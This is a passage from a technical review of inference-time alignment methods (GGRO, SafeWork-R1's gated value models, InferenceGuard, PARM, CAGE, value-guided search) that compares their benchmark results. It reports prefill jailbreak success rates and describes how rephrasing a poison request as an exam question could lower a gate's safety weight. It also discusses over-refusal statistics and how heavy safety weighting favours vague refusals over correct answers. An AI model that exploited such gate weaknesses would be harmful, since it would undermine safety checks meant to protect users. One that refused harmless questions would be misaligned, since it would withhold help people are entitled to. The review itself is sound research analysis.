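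*STARS* (Quamar, Areeb and colleagues, 2025) uses a fixed segment length instead, for two reasons. First, a model can be confidently wrong, in which case its entropy stays low and CARDS checks the text late. Second, a server usually handles many requests together, and if their segments differ in length, the short ones have to wait for the longest. With a check every 15 tokens and 64 requests at a time, STARS produced 185 tokens per second, compared with 120.5 for CARDS and 210 without guidance.

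STARS's responses were probably a bit worse than those from CARDS. Against the unguided model, STARS won or tied 60.2% of the time on Llama-7B and 64.5% on Mistral-7B, while CARDS did so 64.5% and 69.8% of the time. Quamar and colleagues describe this as matching CARDS, which is generous, although 300 prompts are too few to be sure that a gap of 4 or 5 points is real. They also report that CARDS threw away 45 tokens per rejection on average, which would be impossible with the 32-token limit that Li and colleagues suggest, so they may have run CARDS without it.

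### Tokens and chunks together

Integrated Value Guidance, the method of Liu and colleagues, uses implicit values for single tokens and a trained scorer for chunks. For each token, it multiplies the base model's probability by

(tuned model's probability / untuned model's probability)^β

and draws from the result. After every 30 tokens, a trained scorer ranks the chunks in a beam search, and the system keeps the best two.

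On AlpacaEval 2.0, combining token and chunk guidance worked better than using either alone. The unguided Llama-2-7B chat model had a win rate of 10.0% against GPT-4 Turbo. Token guidance alone barely changed this, at 10.1%, while chunk guidance alone raised it to 13.8% and the two together raised it to 16.5%. Best-of-4, with the same number of candidates, reached 12.0%. The 70-billion-parameter version gained less, rising from 16.9% to 19.3% with chunk guidance alone and to 20.7% with both.

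The system must run three models besides the base model, two of them at every token. Liu and colleagues themselves suggest that chunk guidance alone may be more efficient in practice.

Rohatgi and colleagues later gave a theoretical reason why implicit values do better on single tokens. A trained scorer's values can be inconsistent, for example 0.5 for a prefix but 0.7 for every possible next token. Implicit values can't be inconsistent in this way, because they come from two sets of probabilities that each sum to one. They are always the exact values for some reward, if not quite the intended one, and Rohatgi and colleagues prove that this stops errors in the values from multiplying from token to token.

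### Inserting new tokens

All of these rules wait for the base model to write something good. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, use the reward model to suggest words as well. Their method, GGRO, works like this:

1. The base model writes until its entropy passes a threshold.
2. The system computes the gradient of the reward model's score with respect to the tokens. This gives an estimate, for every token in the vocabulary, of how much swapping it in would raise the score.
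3. The system inserts the token with the best estimate, and the base model continues from there to the next uncertain point.
4. The system repeats this several times, each time computing a new gradient from the latest segment, and keeps the segment with the highest score.

The gradient gives only a rough estimate of what swapping a word will do, because it describes the effect of a tiny change and a swap is a larger one. Lin and Zhang call these gradients noisy. When they drew the inserted token at random from the estimates instead of taking the token with the best estimate, the text often became incoherent. The reward model also has to share the base model's vocabulary, unless the system can translate between the two vocabularies.

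Like CARDS, GGRO intervenes only where the base model's uncertainty is high, so it can miss places where a better token is available. Lin and Zhang found that a threshold of 1.5 gave the best compromise on harmful requests. The three-token example would not trigger GGRO at that threshold, even though C is far better than A. Inserted tokens made up about 10% of the text at 1.5. Raising the threshold to 2.0 reduced this to 6% but increased the share of successful attacks from 26% to 38%.

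### The rules side by side

| Rule | What the scorer reads | Size of each choice | How the system chooses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | N complete responses | Whole response | Highest score | Discards almost everything the base model writes |
| Controlled Decoding (tokens) | Prefix plus every next token | One token | Random draw after reweighting | Too many tokens to score |
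| Value Augmented Sampling | Prefix plus top k tokens | One token | Random draw after reweighting | Can't recognise a good token outside the top k |
| ARGS | Prefix plus top k tokens | One token | Highest sum | Slow, and incoherent at high weights |
| Blocks or beams | Prefix plus each sampled block | About 5 to 32 tokens | Highest value | KL divergence can grow with every block |
| CARDS | Prefix plus one segment | Up to the next uncertain token | Accept or rewrite | Misses confident errors, slow in batches |
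| STARS | Prefix plus one segment | 15 or 30 tokens | Accept or rewrite | May cut a thought in half |
| Integrated Value Guidance | Tokens and chunks | One token and 30 tokens | Reweighting, then beam search | Three extra models |
| GGRO | Prefix plus segment, with gradients | Up to the next uncertain token | Highest score among nudged segments | Noisy gradients |

Lin and Zhang also ran several of the rules with the same base model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the same reward model. For the attacks, they took harmful requests and started the model's response with a few compliant words. They measured refusals on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous. MMLU-Pro is a difficult exam covering many subjects.

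| Rule | Successful attacks | Refusals of harmless questions | MMLU-Pro accuracy | Minutes for 100 MMLU-Pro questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 54.0% | 6.0% | 44.1% | – |
| ARGS | 43.1% | 4.0% | 51.4% | 1,455 |
| Rejection sampling, whole responses | 47.1% | 1.6% | 53.2% | 567 |
| Best-of-64 | 34.3% | 0.4% | 52.5% | 1,293 |
| Chunk-level beam search | 34.9% | 1.6% | 51.2% | 1,860 |
| CARDS | 35.6% | 4.4% | 50.3% | 528 |
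| GGRO | 26.2% | 3.6% | 54.0% | 367 |

GGRO was clearly the best at resisting attacks, but it led on MMLU-Pro by less than one point, and best-of-64 refused fewer harmless questions. On shorter dialogue responses, GGRO took 252 minutes, compared with 201 for best-of-64 and 92 for CARDS. GGRO's advantage against attacks also shrank on a 3-billion-parameter model with a weaker reward model, where 59.4% of attacks succeeded under GGRO and 60.5% under CARDS. The scorer was a reward model, not a value model, so the rules that judge unfinished text might do better with a scorer trained to do that.

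### What selection can't reach

Apart from GGRO, these rules can choose only from what the base model proposes, so even a perfect value model can't help when none of the candidates is good. Suppose the warfarin response has already begun to explain the hidden dose, and the next block has a 2% chance of turning into a refusal. Four candidates will include a refusal only 8% of the time, and 64 candidates 73% of the time.

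Reweighting can in principle raise the probability of any token, but only by a limited factor. If values lie between 0 and 1, a strength of 2 multiplies a token's odds by at most e², or about 7.4, so a token with a probability of 0.1% stays below 1%.

Rohatgi and colleagues quantify this with what they call the coverage coefficient. For whole responses, it is the largest ratio of a response's probability under the tilted distribution to its probability under the base model. A system that draws complete responses and rejects the bad ones needs roughly that many draws. For single steps, it is the largest such ratio for any next step, given the text before it. With exact values, a system that draws and rejects one step at a time needs roughly that many draws per step.

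The difference can be enormous. In the earlier example of random strings without the letter c, the step-level coefficient is only 1.5 (1/2 divided by 1/3), so a string of 100 letters takes about 150 single-letter draws. The coefficient for whole strings is 1.5^100, which gives the 400 quadrillion draws mentioned earlier. In general, Rohatgi and colleagues show that the whole-response coefficient can be at least 2^H, where H is the number of steps, even when the step-level coefficient is at most 2.

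This is probably the best theoretical argument for scoring unfinished text, but it depends on exact values. It also doesn't remove the step-level limit. If a good response needs a step that the base model proposes once in a thousand tries, the system will still need about a thousand tries to get that step.

A better base model reduces the number of candidates needed per block. Mudgal and colleagues applied block selection to a model already tuned with DPO, and eight candidates per block gave about the same trade-off between win rate and KL divergence as 32 candidates with the untuned model.

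GGRO gets around the limit for the tokens it inserts, but the base model still writes the rest. When Lin and Zhang removed the gradients and let the base model propose every segment, the share of successful attacks rose from 26% to 38%, while accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell only from 54.0% to 52.9%. A plausible explanation is that one well-placed word can be enough to start a refusal the model can already write, but can't supply a fact the model hasn't learned.

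## Several specialised value models under one gate

All the decoding rules so far need one number per candidate. Shanghai AI Lab's SafeWork-R1 has three value models, so each candidate gets three numbers. SafeWork-R1 combines them in a weighted sum, and a gate sets the weights for each prompt.

### How SafeWork-R1 picks a continuation

The method has five steps:

1. The gate reads the prompt and outputs three weights, for safety, value and knowledge.
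2. SafeWork-R1, as the base model, writes several candidate continuations.
3. Each value model scores every candidate by predicting the finished response's reward on its own dimension.
4. The system multiplies each score by the matching weight, adds the three products and keeps the candidate with the highest total.
5. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 until the response ends. The weights stay the same throughout.

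Shanghai AI Lab's safety and value verifiers apply different standards. The safety verifier sorts responses into six classes, including "safe with refusal", "safe with warning", "unsafe" and "unnecessary refusal". The value verifier rates a response as good only if it fits human values and, when the prompt is malicious, also steers the conversation towards something constructive. A flat refusal can therefore do well on safety but less well on value. Shanghai AI Lab doesn't explicitly say that these verifiers supplied the rewards for training the value models, but they are the most likely source.

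Much depends on the gate. For example, suppose the base model has two candidate responses to the warfarin question. One refuses both parts, and the other answers both, including how to hide the double dose.

| Candidate | Safety | Value | Knowledge | Total, weights 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | Total, weights 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.87 | 0.42 |
| Answers both parts | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.79 |

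The scores are the same in both cases, so the change in weights alone reverses the choice. With the value weight held at 0.1, the choice switches when the safety weight drops below about 0.38. Even with three accurate value models, the system can therefore select the harmful response if the gate misclassifies the warfarin prompt as an ordinary medical question, which it closely resembles. The gate is a single point of failure because it sets the weights before the response begins and no later step corrects them.

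Too much weight on safety can instead favour a vague refusal over a correct answer. With weights of 0.8 on safety and 0.1 on knowledge, a difference of 0.05 in the safety score cancels out a difference of 0.4 in the knowledge score. A vague "I can't give medical advice" would then beat a correct warning about ibuprofen if it scored 0.06 higher on safety and 0.4 lower on knowledge. The warfarin prompt needs knowledge for its first half and caution for its second, but the gate can give it only one set of weights.

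Shanghai AI Lab calls the gate "lightweight" but doesn't explain how it trained the gate or how often the gate picks bad weights.

### What the experiment found

Shanghai AI Lab tested the system on three sets of its own prompts, one for each dimension. At each step, the system compared four candidates and kept one (a beam width of 1). The settings also include "100 lookahead steps", which Shanghai AI Lab doesn't define. Each candidate most likely runs for 100 tokens, so a response of the maximum 2,048 tokens would involve about 20 choices. The unguided runs used the same sampling settings without the value models.

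The last column of the table gives the gain as a share of the distance to 100, calculated from the published scores.

| Measure | Prompts | Unguided | Guided | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, scored by a verifier | 1,000 | 77.1 | 93.8 | 73% |
| Value, scored by a verifier | 2,200 | 96.2 | 97.5 | 34% |
| Knowledge, scored by a verifier | 4,700 | 74.7 | 75.6 | 4% |
| Knowledge, accuracy by fixed rules | 4,700 | 49.2 | 54.3 | 10% |

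The safety gain is large, and with 1,000 prompts it is very unlikely to be chance. The five-point gain in knowledge accuracy is also about five times its standard error. Oddly, the knowledge verifier's score started 25 points above accuracy and hardly moved as accuracy rose. The verifier and the fixed rules measure different things, and the rules are easier to trust, especially if the verifier also supplied the training signal.

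The safety result is hard to interpret because several figures are missing, most importantly the rate of unnecessary refusals in the guided runs. A system that refused every prompt would probably do very well on a set of dangerous requests. SafeWork-R1 accepts 99.2% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, but Shanghai AI Lab reports this figure for the model in general, not for a guided run. The lab also reports guidance results only on internal test sets, although it ran the model on four public safety benchmarks.

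There is also no result for best-of-4, which would have generated roughly as much text. Shanghai AI Lab says that guidance has no decisive advantage on knowledge, especially compared with best-of-N with the same amount of compute, but gives no numbers. Best-of-4 could also do well on safety. If the score of 77.1 meant every prompt had a 77.1% chance of a safe response, four independent responses would include a safe one 99.7% of the time. Real prompts vary in difficulty, so the true figure must be lower, but it could still be above 93.8%.

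The results don't separate the reasoning trace from the final answer either, so the safety gain might come from better reasoning, a better answer after the same reasoning, or both. In Shanghai AI Lab's diagram of the method, the first continuation the system picks is already a refusal sentence, although SafeWork-R1 normally reasons before it answers.

### Why safety gained the most

Shanghai AI Lab's explanation is that safe responses are more alike than knowledgeable ones. Most good responses to a clearly harmful request are some form of refusal, which is easy to recognise. A good answer to a knowledge question can take many forms and has to be accurate, deep and perhaps original, so the knowledge model has a vaguer target.

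The shares in the table fit this explanation. Value gained only 1.3 points, but it started at 96.2 and had little room to improve. Knowledge had the most room to improve and closed the smallest share of its gap.

Evidence from programming suggests that convergence isn't essential, though. Ramesh and Huang (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Test-Time Scoring for LLM and VLM Candidate Selection*, had two language models write eight complete programs for each of 150 competition problems. Keeping the program that passed the most available tests raised the share of hidden tests passed from 48% to 68% for one model and from 38% to 60% for the other. Correct programs can look very different, but selection still helped because running a program is a reliable way to check it. So the variety of good answers may matter less than whether the scorer can separate good answers from bad ones. Convergence probably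 helps value models in particular, because an opening like "I can't help with" shows how the answer will end, while the opening of a factual answer usually doesn't.

Another possible explanation is that the base model often generates no good candidate for a knowledge prompt, whereas it can almost always write a refusal. If every knowledge prompt had a 49.2% chance of a correct answer, four independent attempts would include at least one correct answer 93% of the time, but the guided system reached only 54.3%. Either the base model tends to get the same questions wrong on every attempt, in which case no scorer could help, or it generated correct answers and the knowledge value model missed them. The share of prompts with at least one correct answer in four attempts would show which, but Shanghai AI Lab doesn't report it.

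### Does the gate help?

Shanghai AI Lab doesn't report the obvious test of the gate, which is to compare it with fixed, equal weights on the same three value models. Its test sets would also have made gating easy, since each set covers a single dimension and the gate only has to classify the prompt by type. Prompts that mix dimensions would be a harder test.

Ramesh and Huang compared a similar component with equal weights. In their system, a language model reads the task before it sees any candidates, chooses which scorers apply and gives each a weight, usually between 0.5 and 2. The scorers judge complete candidates, not prefixes. On four benchmarks, covering secure code, robot plans, competitive programming and questions about documents, the chosen weights did no better overall than equal weights. On secure code, equal weights matched or beat them for three of the four models that wrote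 the programs. On robot plans, both weightings got the same combined score for success and safety.

Learning the weights from data helped only slightly. Ramesh and Huang fitted a linear combination to the secure-code results that scored 0.02 higher on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and put nearly all its weight on the results of running tests. On competitive programming, the test results worked better alone than combined with other scores, which mostly diluted the useful signal from the tests.

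Ramesh and Huang explain that their candidates had already passed strict checks, and the survivors' scores were so close that changing the weights rarely changed the winner. SafeWork-R1 has no such filter, so its candidates probably differ more. Its weights can also differ more. The example in its diagram gives safety a weight of 0.8, which leaves 0.2 for the other two if the weights sum to one. The gate in SafeWork-R1 therefore has more influence on the output than Ramesh and Huang's component, and so do its mistakes. Their result still means that the more complicated design needs evidence to justify it, though it doesn't show that the gate is useless.

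### Worst cases, budgets and strict checks

In a weighted sum, a high score on one dimension can make up for a low score on another. Other rules limit this. We can compare the rules by adding a third candidate to the warfarin example. This candidate warns about ibuprofen, then begins to discuss whether the sleeping tablets can be crushed. It scores 0.6 for safety, 0.7 for value and 0.8 for knowledge.

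| Rule | Refuses everything | Answers both parts | Warns, then discusses crushing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.87 | 0.30 | 0.63 | Refuses everything |
| Weights 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.42 | 0.79 | 0.77 | Answers both parts |
| Equal weights | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.70 | Warns, then discusses crushing |
| Lowest of the three scores | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.60 | Warns, then discusses crushing |
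| Safety of at least 0.7, then weights 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.42 | Out | Out | Refuses everything |

*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* uses a softer version of the worst-case rule. For each block of text, the system samples candidates and scores them with one value model per goal. It starts with equal weights on the goals and adjusts them in small steps towards the combination that gives the candidates the lowest scores overall. It then keeps the candidate with the highest weighted total. Neither a user nor a gate supplies the weights, and they can change as the response grows.

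On UltraFeedback, a dataset with five goals, equal weights lowered safety while improving the other goals. The worst-case method raised safety, the lowest-scoring goal, but its advantage was small when GPT-4o judged the responses. GPT-4o rated each response separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and a method won if its lower rating beat the unguided model's lower rating. The worst-case method won 59.1% of the time and equal weights won 57.6%, a difference that could easily be chance with about 1,000 prompts.

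A strict worst-case rule can also give up a large gain on one goal for a tiny gain on another. Suppose that no candidate contains the right answer, so all the knowledge scores are around 0.3. The rule would prefer a candidate with 0.30 for knowledge and 0.4 for safety to one with 0.29 and 0.95. It also assumes that 0.3 means the same on every scale, which three separately trained value models don't guarantee.

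InferenceGuard treats safety as a budget. Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, use a cost model that gives each new piece of text a safety cost of zero or more. The whole response has a fixed budget, which was 10 in their experiments. The system carries the remaining budget along as part of its state. Leaving out a discount factor, the update is

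remaining budget = previous remaining budget − cost of the new text

If the first three blocks use 3, 0 and 4 units of a 10-unit budget, 3 units are left. The system then can't choose a useful block that needs 5 units, although it could have chosen the same block at the start. SafeWork-R1 keeps no such running total, though its value models do read the whole prefix.

The value model in InferenceGuard is a small network that reads the base model's internal states. It predicts whether the budget will last to the end of the response and how helpful the finished response will be. During beam search, InferenceGuard scores a candidate by its predicted helpfulness if the candidate seems likely to stay within the budget. Otherwise, it gives the candidate a penalty too large for any amount of helpfulness to offset. If it finds no safe candidate, it samples again and blocks the tokens that the failed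 candidates used at the same positions.

Ji and colleagues compared this with versions of best-of-N, beam search and ARGS that subtracted a weighted safety cost. Some of those versions had a reasonable average cost, but none reliably kept individual responses within the budget. They were also too cautious when responses were already safe, which made those responses less helpful. A fixed weight applies the same pressure throughout, even when the budget is not close to running out and so does not matter yet.

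"Almost surely" in the title means with probability one. Ji and colleagues treat going over the budget as infinitely costly and prove that, if at least one way of generating text still has a finite expected cost, the best one stays within the budget with probability one. The proof applies to the exact optimum, whereas the real system relies on a trained value model and a limited number of candidates. The system kept 91.04% of responses within the budget for Alpaca-7B, which had no safety training, and 100% for Beaver-7B-v3, which had been trained for safety. In both cases, a response counted as safe if the cost model's total stayed below 10, so harm that the cost model missed wasn't counted.

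Ramesh and Huang go further and remove bad candidates before weighing any scores. For code, a program must parse, import without errors and run on one example, or the system rejects it whatever its other scores. The system converts the remaining scores to a common scale from 0 to 1 and adds up their weighted logarithms. This penalises very low scores more than a plain sum does, but it isn't a substitute for a strict check. In the first warfarin example, with weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the refusal would win under a logarithmic sum only if the harmful response's safety score fell below about 0.0002.

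The gains were largest where the base model was weakest. With gpt-oss-20B answering questions about documents, the share of responses that were both correct and free of unsupported claims rose from 0.58 to 0.79. Where the first response was already usually good, selection added little and sometimes made results slightly worse. On secure code, the safety score of Qwen3-Coder rose from 0.66 to 0.94, partly because of how it is scored. If no candidate passes the strict checks, the system gives no answer, which Ramesh and Huang count as fully safe and entirely unhelpful. This happened on 16% of the tasks, so up to 0.16 of the 0.28 gain may come from unanswered tasks. The joint score for correct and secure code, which gives no credit for unanswered tasks, rose less, from 0.63 to 0.75.

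Strict checks would protect SafeWork-R1 from a bad set of weights, as the last row of the warfarin table shows, but it is hard to find a check reliable enough to have a veto. A compiler is reliable enough, but judging the request to hide the double dose requires a trained scorer, which would make mistakes. Ramesh and Huang deliberately give scores from trained models no veto, and they acknowledge that their system has no strict checks on purely open-ended tasks.

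### One scorer for every set of weights

SafeWork-R1 trains its value models separately and combines them afterwards. *PARM* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) argues that separately trained scorers can conflict when a system adds their scores. It criticises GenARM, which trains one small language model per goal and multiplies each one's next-token probabilities into the base model's. These small models work much like the implicit value functions described earlier.

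PARM replaces them with a single scorer that takes the weights as an input. At each training step, Lin and colleagues draw a random set of weights, such as 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness, and train the scorer on the preference data for each goal in those proportions. The weights act on the scorer through a small adapter:

θ(α) = θ₀ + s · B · W(α) · A

Here θ₀ stands for the fixed original parameters, α for the weights and s for a scaling constant. A and B are thin matrices, and W(α) is a tiny matrix between them, part of which depends on α. Changing the weights therefore changes the scorer without retraining.

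Lin and colleagues compared the methods by hypervolume, which measures the range of score combinations that a method matches or beats across all the weight settings. With Alpaca-7B as the base model, PARM reached 113.4 and GenARM 99.3. They also varied the weights for a single request for help with insurance fraud. The response lists ways to cheat when all the weight is on helpfulness, but refuses and suggests legal ways to save money when all of it is on harmlessness. With equal weights, it offers to "reduce the risk of getting caught for insurance fraud" and then advises the user to make accurate claims and see a lawyer. Lin and colleagues describe this type of response as both helpful and harmless, but it seems muddled, since it offers to help with fraud and then gives advice on claiming honestly.

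Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment*, object to any use of weighted sums, arguing that they hide conflicts between goals. Their method, CAGE, treats each goal as a player in a game. A player can offer incentives that make tokens more likely, but the incentive for a token can't exceed the player's own score for it times the user's weight for that goal. At every token, the system looks for an equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only its own incentives.

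Chen and colleagues prove that the game's equilibrium maximises the user's weighted sum of scores minus two penalties. One is the KL divergence from the base model, multiplied by the number of goals. The other applies when a candidate token becomes much less likely than it was under the base model. The user's weights still determine which goals matter, and the game mainly limits how far the system moves from the base model to pursue them.

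On helpfulness and harmlessness, CAGE had a hypervolume of 261, compared with 111 for GenARM and 103 for PARM. With humour as a third goal and a different base model, its advantage over GenARM almost disappeared, at 7.26 against 7.17 on a different scale. PARM also did worse than GenARM in these experiments, the reverse of what Lin and colleagues had found with the same base model and the same source of prompts. The setups differed in details such as the maximum response length, but the conflicting results leave the ranking of PARM and GenARM uncertain.

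*Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) uses a design closer to SafeWork-R1's. It trains a process reward model for each goal and uses it to choose among sampled continuations at natural breaks in the text. Each reward model improved results on the goal it was trained for. But a single general reward model also worked across domains and gave balanced improvements, so it is unclear whether three specialised models are worth maintaining. One practical advantage of specialised models is that a developer can replace the safety model without changing the knowledge model.

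### When the value models disagree

Two value models disagree when one ranks a candidate first and the other ranks it low. SafeWork-R1 resolves the disagreement by weighting the models' scores, and the total does not show that they disagreed. A developer could log large disagreements and send those prompts to a person or a stronger model, but SafeWork-R1's published method does not include this step.

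Some goals appear to conflict only because none of the sampled candidates satisfies them all. On the warfarin question, one response can satisfy both safety and knowledge. In the toy case from the first section, the base model wrote such a response 20% of the time. A sample of four complete responses would include at least one 59% of the time, and a sample of 16 would include at least one 97% of the time. Such a response scores well on every dimension, so it is chosen under almost any weights. Drawing more candidates can therefore work better than adjusting the weights. It would not resolve the conflict in the insurance fraud request, because no response can be both fully helpful to a fraudster and harmless.

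Small scoring errors can also change the outcome when candidates are close. If two candidates have totals of 0.61 and 0.60, an error of 0.02 in one score can switch the response from an answer to a refusal. *Swiss-Knife* (2026) proves that always taking the top score has unlimited sensitivity to corrupted rewards, while a method that compares candidates in pairs changes only in proportion to the corruption. In its experiments, the pairwise method cut judge-rated toxicity by 47% compared with a method that always picks the same winner.

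The methods also differ in who controls the balance. In SafeWork-R1, the developer trains the gate, but the user has some influence over the weights because the gate's only input is the prompt. Someone who phrased a request for a poison as a chemistry exam question might get a high knowledge weight and a low safety weight. PARM and CAGE let the user set the weights directly. *MATO* (2026) starts from the user's weights and optimises them during generation, while a fixed instruction containing the original weights keeps the text stable. In InferenceGuard, the developer sets the size of the budget. Ramesh and Huang let a language model choose within the developer's limits, and the developer can force a safety check to stay on.

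User control makes sense for humour or length, but less so for harmlessness, since PARM explains how to commit fraud when its harmlessness weight is zero. *Pluralistic AI Alignment Requires Inference-Time Multi-Objective Control*, a paper from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, distinguishes goals that people may trade off from constraints that should not be negotiable. For a system like SafeWork-R1, this would mean fixing a minimum weight for safety and letting the gate set the weights above it. The minimum would be only as good as the safety model behind it, but the gate could no longer switch that model off by misjudging a prompt.

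Even if a method doesn't require the developer to set weights, the developer must still choose which goals to include. Under equal weights, adding a second safety model that gives nearly the same scores as the first doubles the influence of safety, while under a worst-case rule it changes almost nothing. Adding goals that differ makes the task harder. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* tested up to ten goals, including autonomy, compassion and the right to life. The lowest score fell as the number of goals grew, under both equal and worst-case weights.

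## Guiding reasoning steps towards correct answers

Guidance raised SafeWork-R1's safety score far more than its accuracy on knowledge questions. Mathematics is a cleaner test of whether value models can make answers more correct, because a program can check the final answer against the known one and the training labels are reliable. Scoring the reasoning trace that precedes the answer is harder, because the trace can run to more than ten thousand tokens, it has no clear steps, and a mistake in the middle doesn't always make the final answer wrong.

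### Steps without edges

Early step scorers treated each line as a step, which suits short textbook solutions. But Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that a single trace from a DeepSeek reasoning model typically contains hundreds of line breaks, some in the middle of a thought. Suppose a model must find an odd number whose square lies between 140 and 200, and writes, "Try 12. Its square is 144, which is in range. Wait, 12 is even. So 13, which gives 169." This could count as one step or four. If it counts as four, a scorer that rejects the trace after "Try 12" stops it from reaching the right answer.

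Language models commonly recover from wrong steps. In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that 15.3% of the solutions in ProcessBench, a set of mathematical solutions with steps labelled by people, contained a wrong step but ended with the correct answer. Process reward models usually learn from data that stops at the first wrong step, on the assumption that everything after it is wrong too. At test time, the lowest step score often becomes the score of the whole trace, so a trace with step scores of 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9 gets 0.1 even if the third step fixed the second. The process reward models did particularly badly on these recovered solutions, and the larger ones did worse than the smaller ones. Scorers that judged the whole solution at once improved with size.

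A value model should score a prefix that contains a mistake by how often the base model recovers from it, so a prefix with six recoveries in ten attempts is worth 0.6. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) treats credit for such recoveries as label noise, and filters out completions that reach the right answer by explicitly correcting an earlier step. This filtering makes sense for a scorer that has to find wrong steps, but it would give a value model the wrong target.

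### Process reward models since 2023

Step scoring became popular with *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), in which Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI used human labels for the individual steps of mathematical solutions. According to *Beyond Content Safety* (2026), this worked better than supervising only the outcome, and the team released its labels as the PRM800K dataset. Human labels are expensive, so later teams used a language model to judge the steps, or had a model finish the solution several times from each step and counted the correct answers.

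Researchers still publish new process reward models in 2026, but these models still struggle with long traces that include self-correction. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes the usual training label as the position of the first wrong step. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) restricts its main method to reasoning without reflection or backtracking, and only conceptually extends the method to reasoning that includes them. However, newer models need fewer step-level labels. The scorer in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) slightly beat Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, a widely used model with far more step-level training data, at picking the best of several complete solutions.

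Using these scores to steer unfinished solutions has been less successful. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) tested several search methods on 23 sets of mathematics problems. Best-of-8 got 72.7% right and the best search method 71.9%, although search generated considerably more text. The correlation between score and correctness was about 0.5 near the end of a solution but only 0.37 ten steps earlier. The experiment used one process reward model and one base model, which did not write long traces. The evidence for step scores is even weaker outside mathematics. Across 14 subjects, Lee and colleagues found that an ordinary step scorer did no better than a scorer trained only on outcomes, and that the best results came from a model that wrote out an assessment of the whole solution before judging it.

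Developers also use process reward models to train language models, the other main use listed in *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025). In *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026), a data analysis agent trained with step rewards outperformed one trained with outcome rewards alone.

### Value-Guided Search

Wang and colleagues avoid defining steps altogether. They built their training data like this:

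1. Four DeepSeek models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, wrote a total of 14 reasoning traces for each of about 50,000 mathematics problems.
2. The researchers cut each trace at four random points and had the smallest model finish the response from each cut.
3. A program labelled each finished response as correct, incorrect or incomplete, where incomplete means that it hit the limit of 16,384 tokens.
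4. The researchers dropped the problems that the small model never solved, which left 45,000 problems and 2.5 million responses.

The value model is a copy of the smallest DeepSeek model with a new output layer for the three labels. The value is the probability it gives to "correct". Training follows the FUDGE recipe, except that one model can write the start of a response and another the rest, and the value model learns only from the second part. Four models write the starts, which makes them varied, but the value is always the small model's chance of finishing correctly. Wang and colleagues say they favoured cutting responses early, where prediction is harder, but their formula favours late cuts, so either the description or the formula must be wrong.

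During generation, the system runs a beam search with blocks of 4,096 tokens, or roughly 3,000 words. With a budget of N responses, it uses N/2 beams and two continuations of each. It makes at most four choices per response. With larger budgets, it splits the responses across several independent searches so that they don't all share the same opening. It then chooses the answer by a vote among the finished responses, weighting each by its value.

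The blocks are much longer than the 5 to 32 tokens used by the methods described earlier. Wang and colleagues tried sizes from 16 to 16,384 tokens, and 4,096 worked best at every budget they tested, even though smaller blocks allow finer control.

The test set was 120 problems from the 2024 and 2025 editions of two American high school competitions, AIME and HMMT. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with the 1.5-billion-parameter base model and a budget of 256 responses.

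| Scorer | Weighted vote, no search | Search, then weighted vote |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain majority vote) | 39.7 | – |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 7 billion parameters | 39.8 | 40.2 |
| Math-Shepherd, 7 billion parameters | 41.2 | 41.6 |
| Reward model trained on the same data, 1.5 billion | 40.6 | 42.3 |
| Value model, 1.5 billion | 43.2 | 45.7 |

A single response was correct only 19.4% of the time. The value model beat both process reward models despite being much smaller, probably because the process reward models had learned from short solutions. But more than half of its six-point lead over the plain majority vote comes from weighting the votes of complete responses. Guiding the unfinished traces adds 2.5 points, or three problems out of 120. This guidance does seem to help, since accuracy was lower when the researchers ran the same search with randomly chosen blocks.

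Best-of-N did worse than the weighted vote at every budget. Search also brought no comparable benefit when the system picked the highest-scoring response at the end instead of holding a vote. Needing a vote limits the method to tasks where a program can tell that two answers are the same, which is possible for competition answers but not for the responses to the warfarin question.

All the rows involve about the same amount of generated text. Wang and colleagues put the value model's share of the computation far below 1%, but they count only one token per block for it. A separate model has to process every token it scores, so one as large as the base model roughly doubles the arithmetic, although it adds less delay because it can process a block's tokens in parallel. The weighted vote requires this extra computation and the plain majority vote doesn't, so comparing the two columns is fairer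 than comparing search with the first row.

### Checking the trace with a program

A value model's score is a forecast. For some tasks, a program can instead check whether the reasoning so far breaks a rule. Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues (2026), in *interwhen*, do this on a single trace, without sampling alternatives:

1. At regular intervals, the system copies the trace so far and asks the same model to write down its current state, such as the moves it has made through a maze.
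2. A program checks that state against the rules while the original trace continues.
3. If the program finds an error, the system deletes everything after the copied point, adds a message such as "Wait, I made an error at Step 4", and lets the model continue.
4. After five failed corrections, the system gives no answer.

The copy solves the problem of step boundaries because the model can reason in any order, and only the extracted state has to follow a fixed format. Extraction was also reliable in the tests, where 5 of about 12,000 maze states were wrong and 15 were missing.

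Bhat and colleagues compared this with best-of-4, in which the base model, a Qwen3 reasoning model with 30 billion parameters, itself judged four complete responses. Token use is relative to one unguided response.

| Task | Unguided | interwhen | Tokens, interwhen | Best-of-4, about 400% of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
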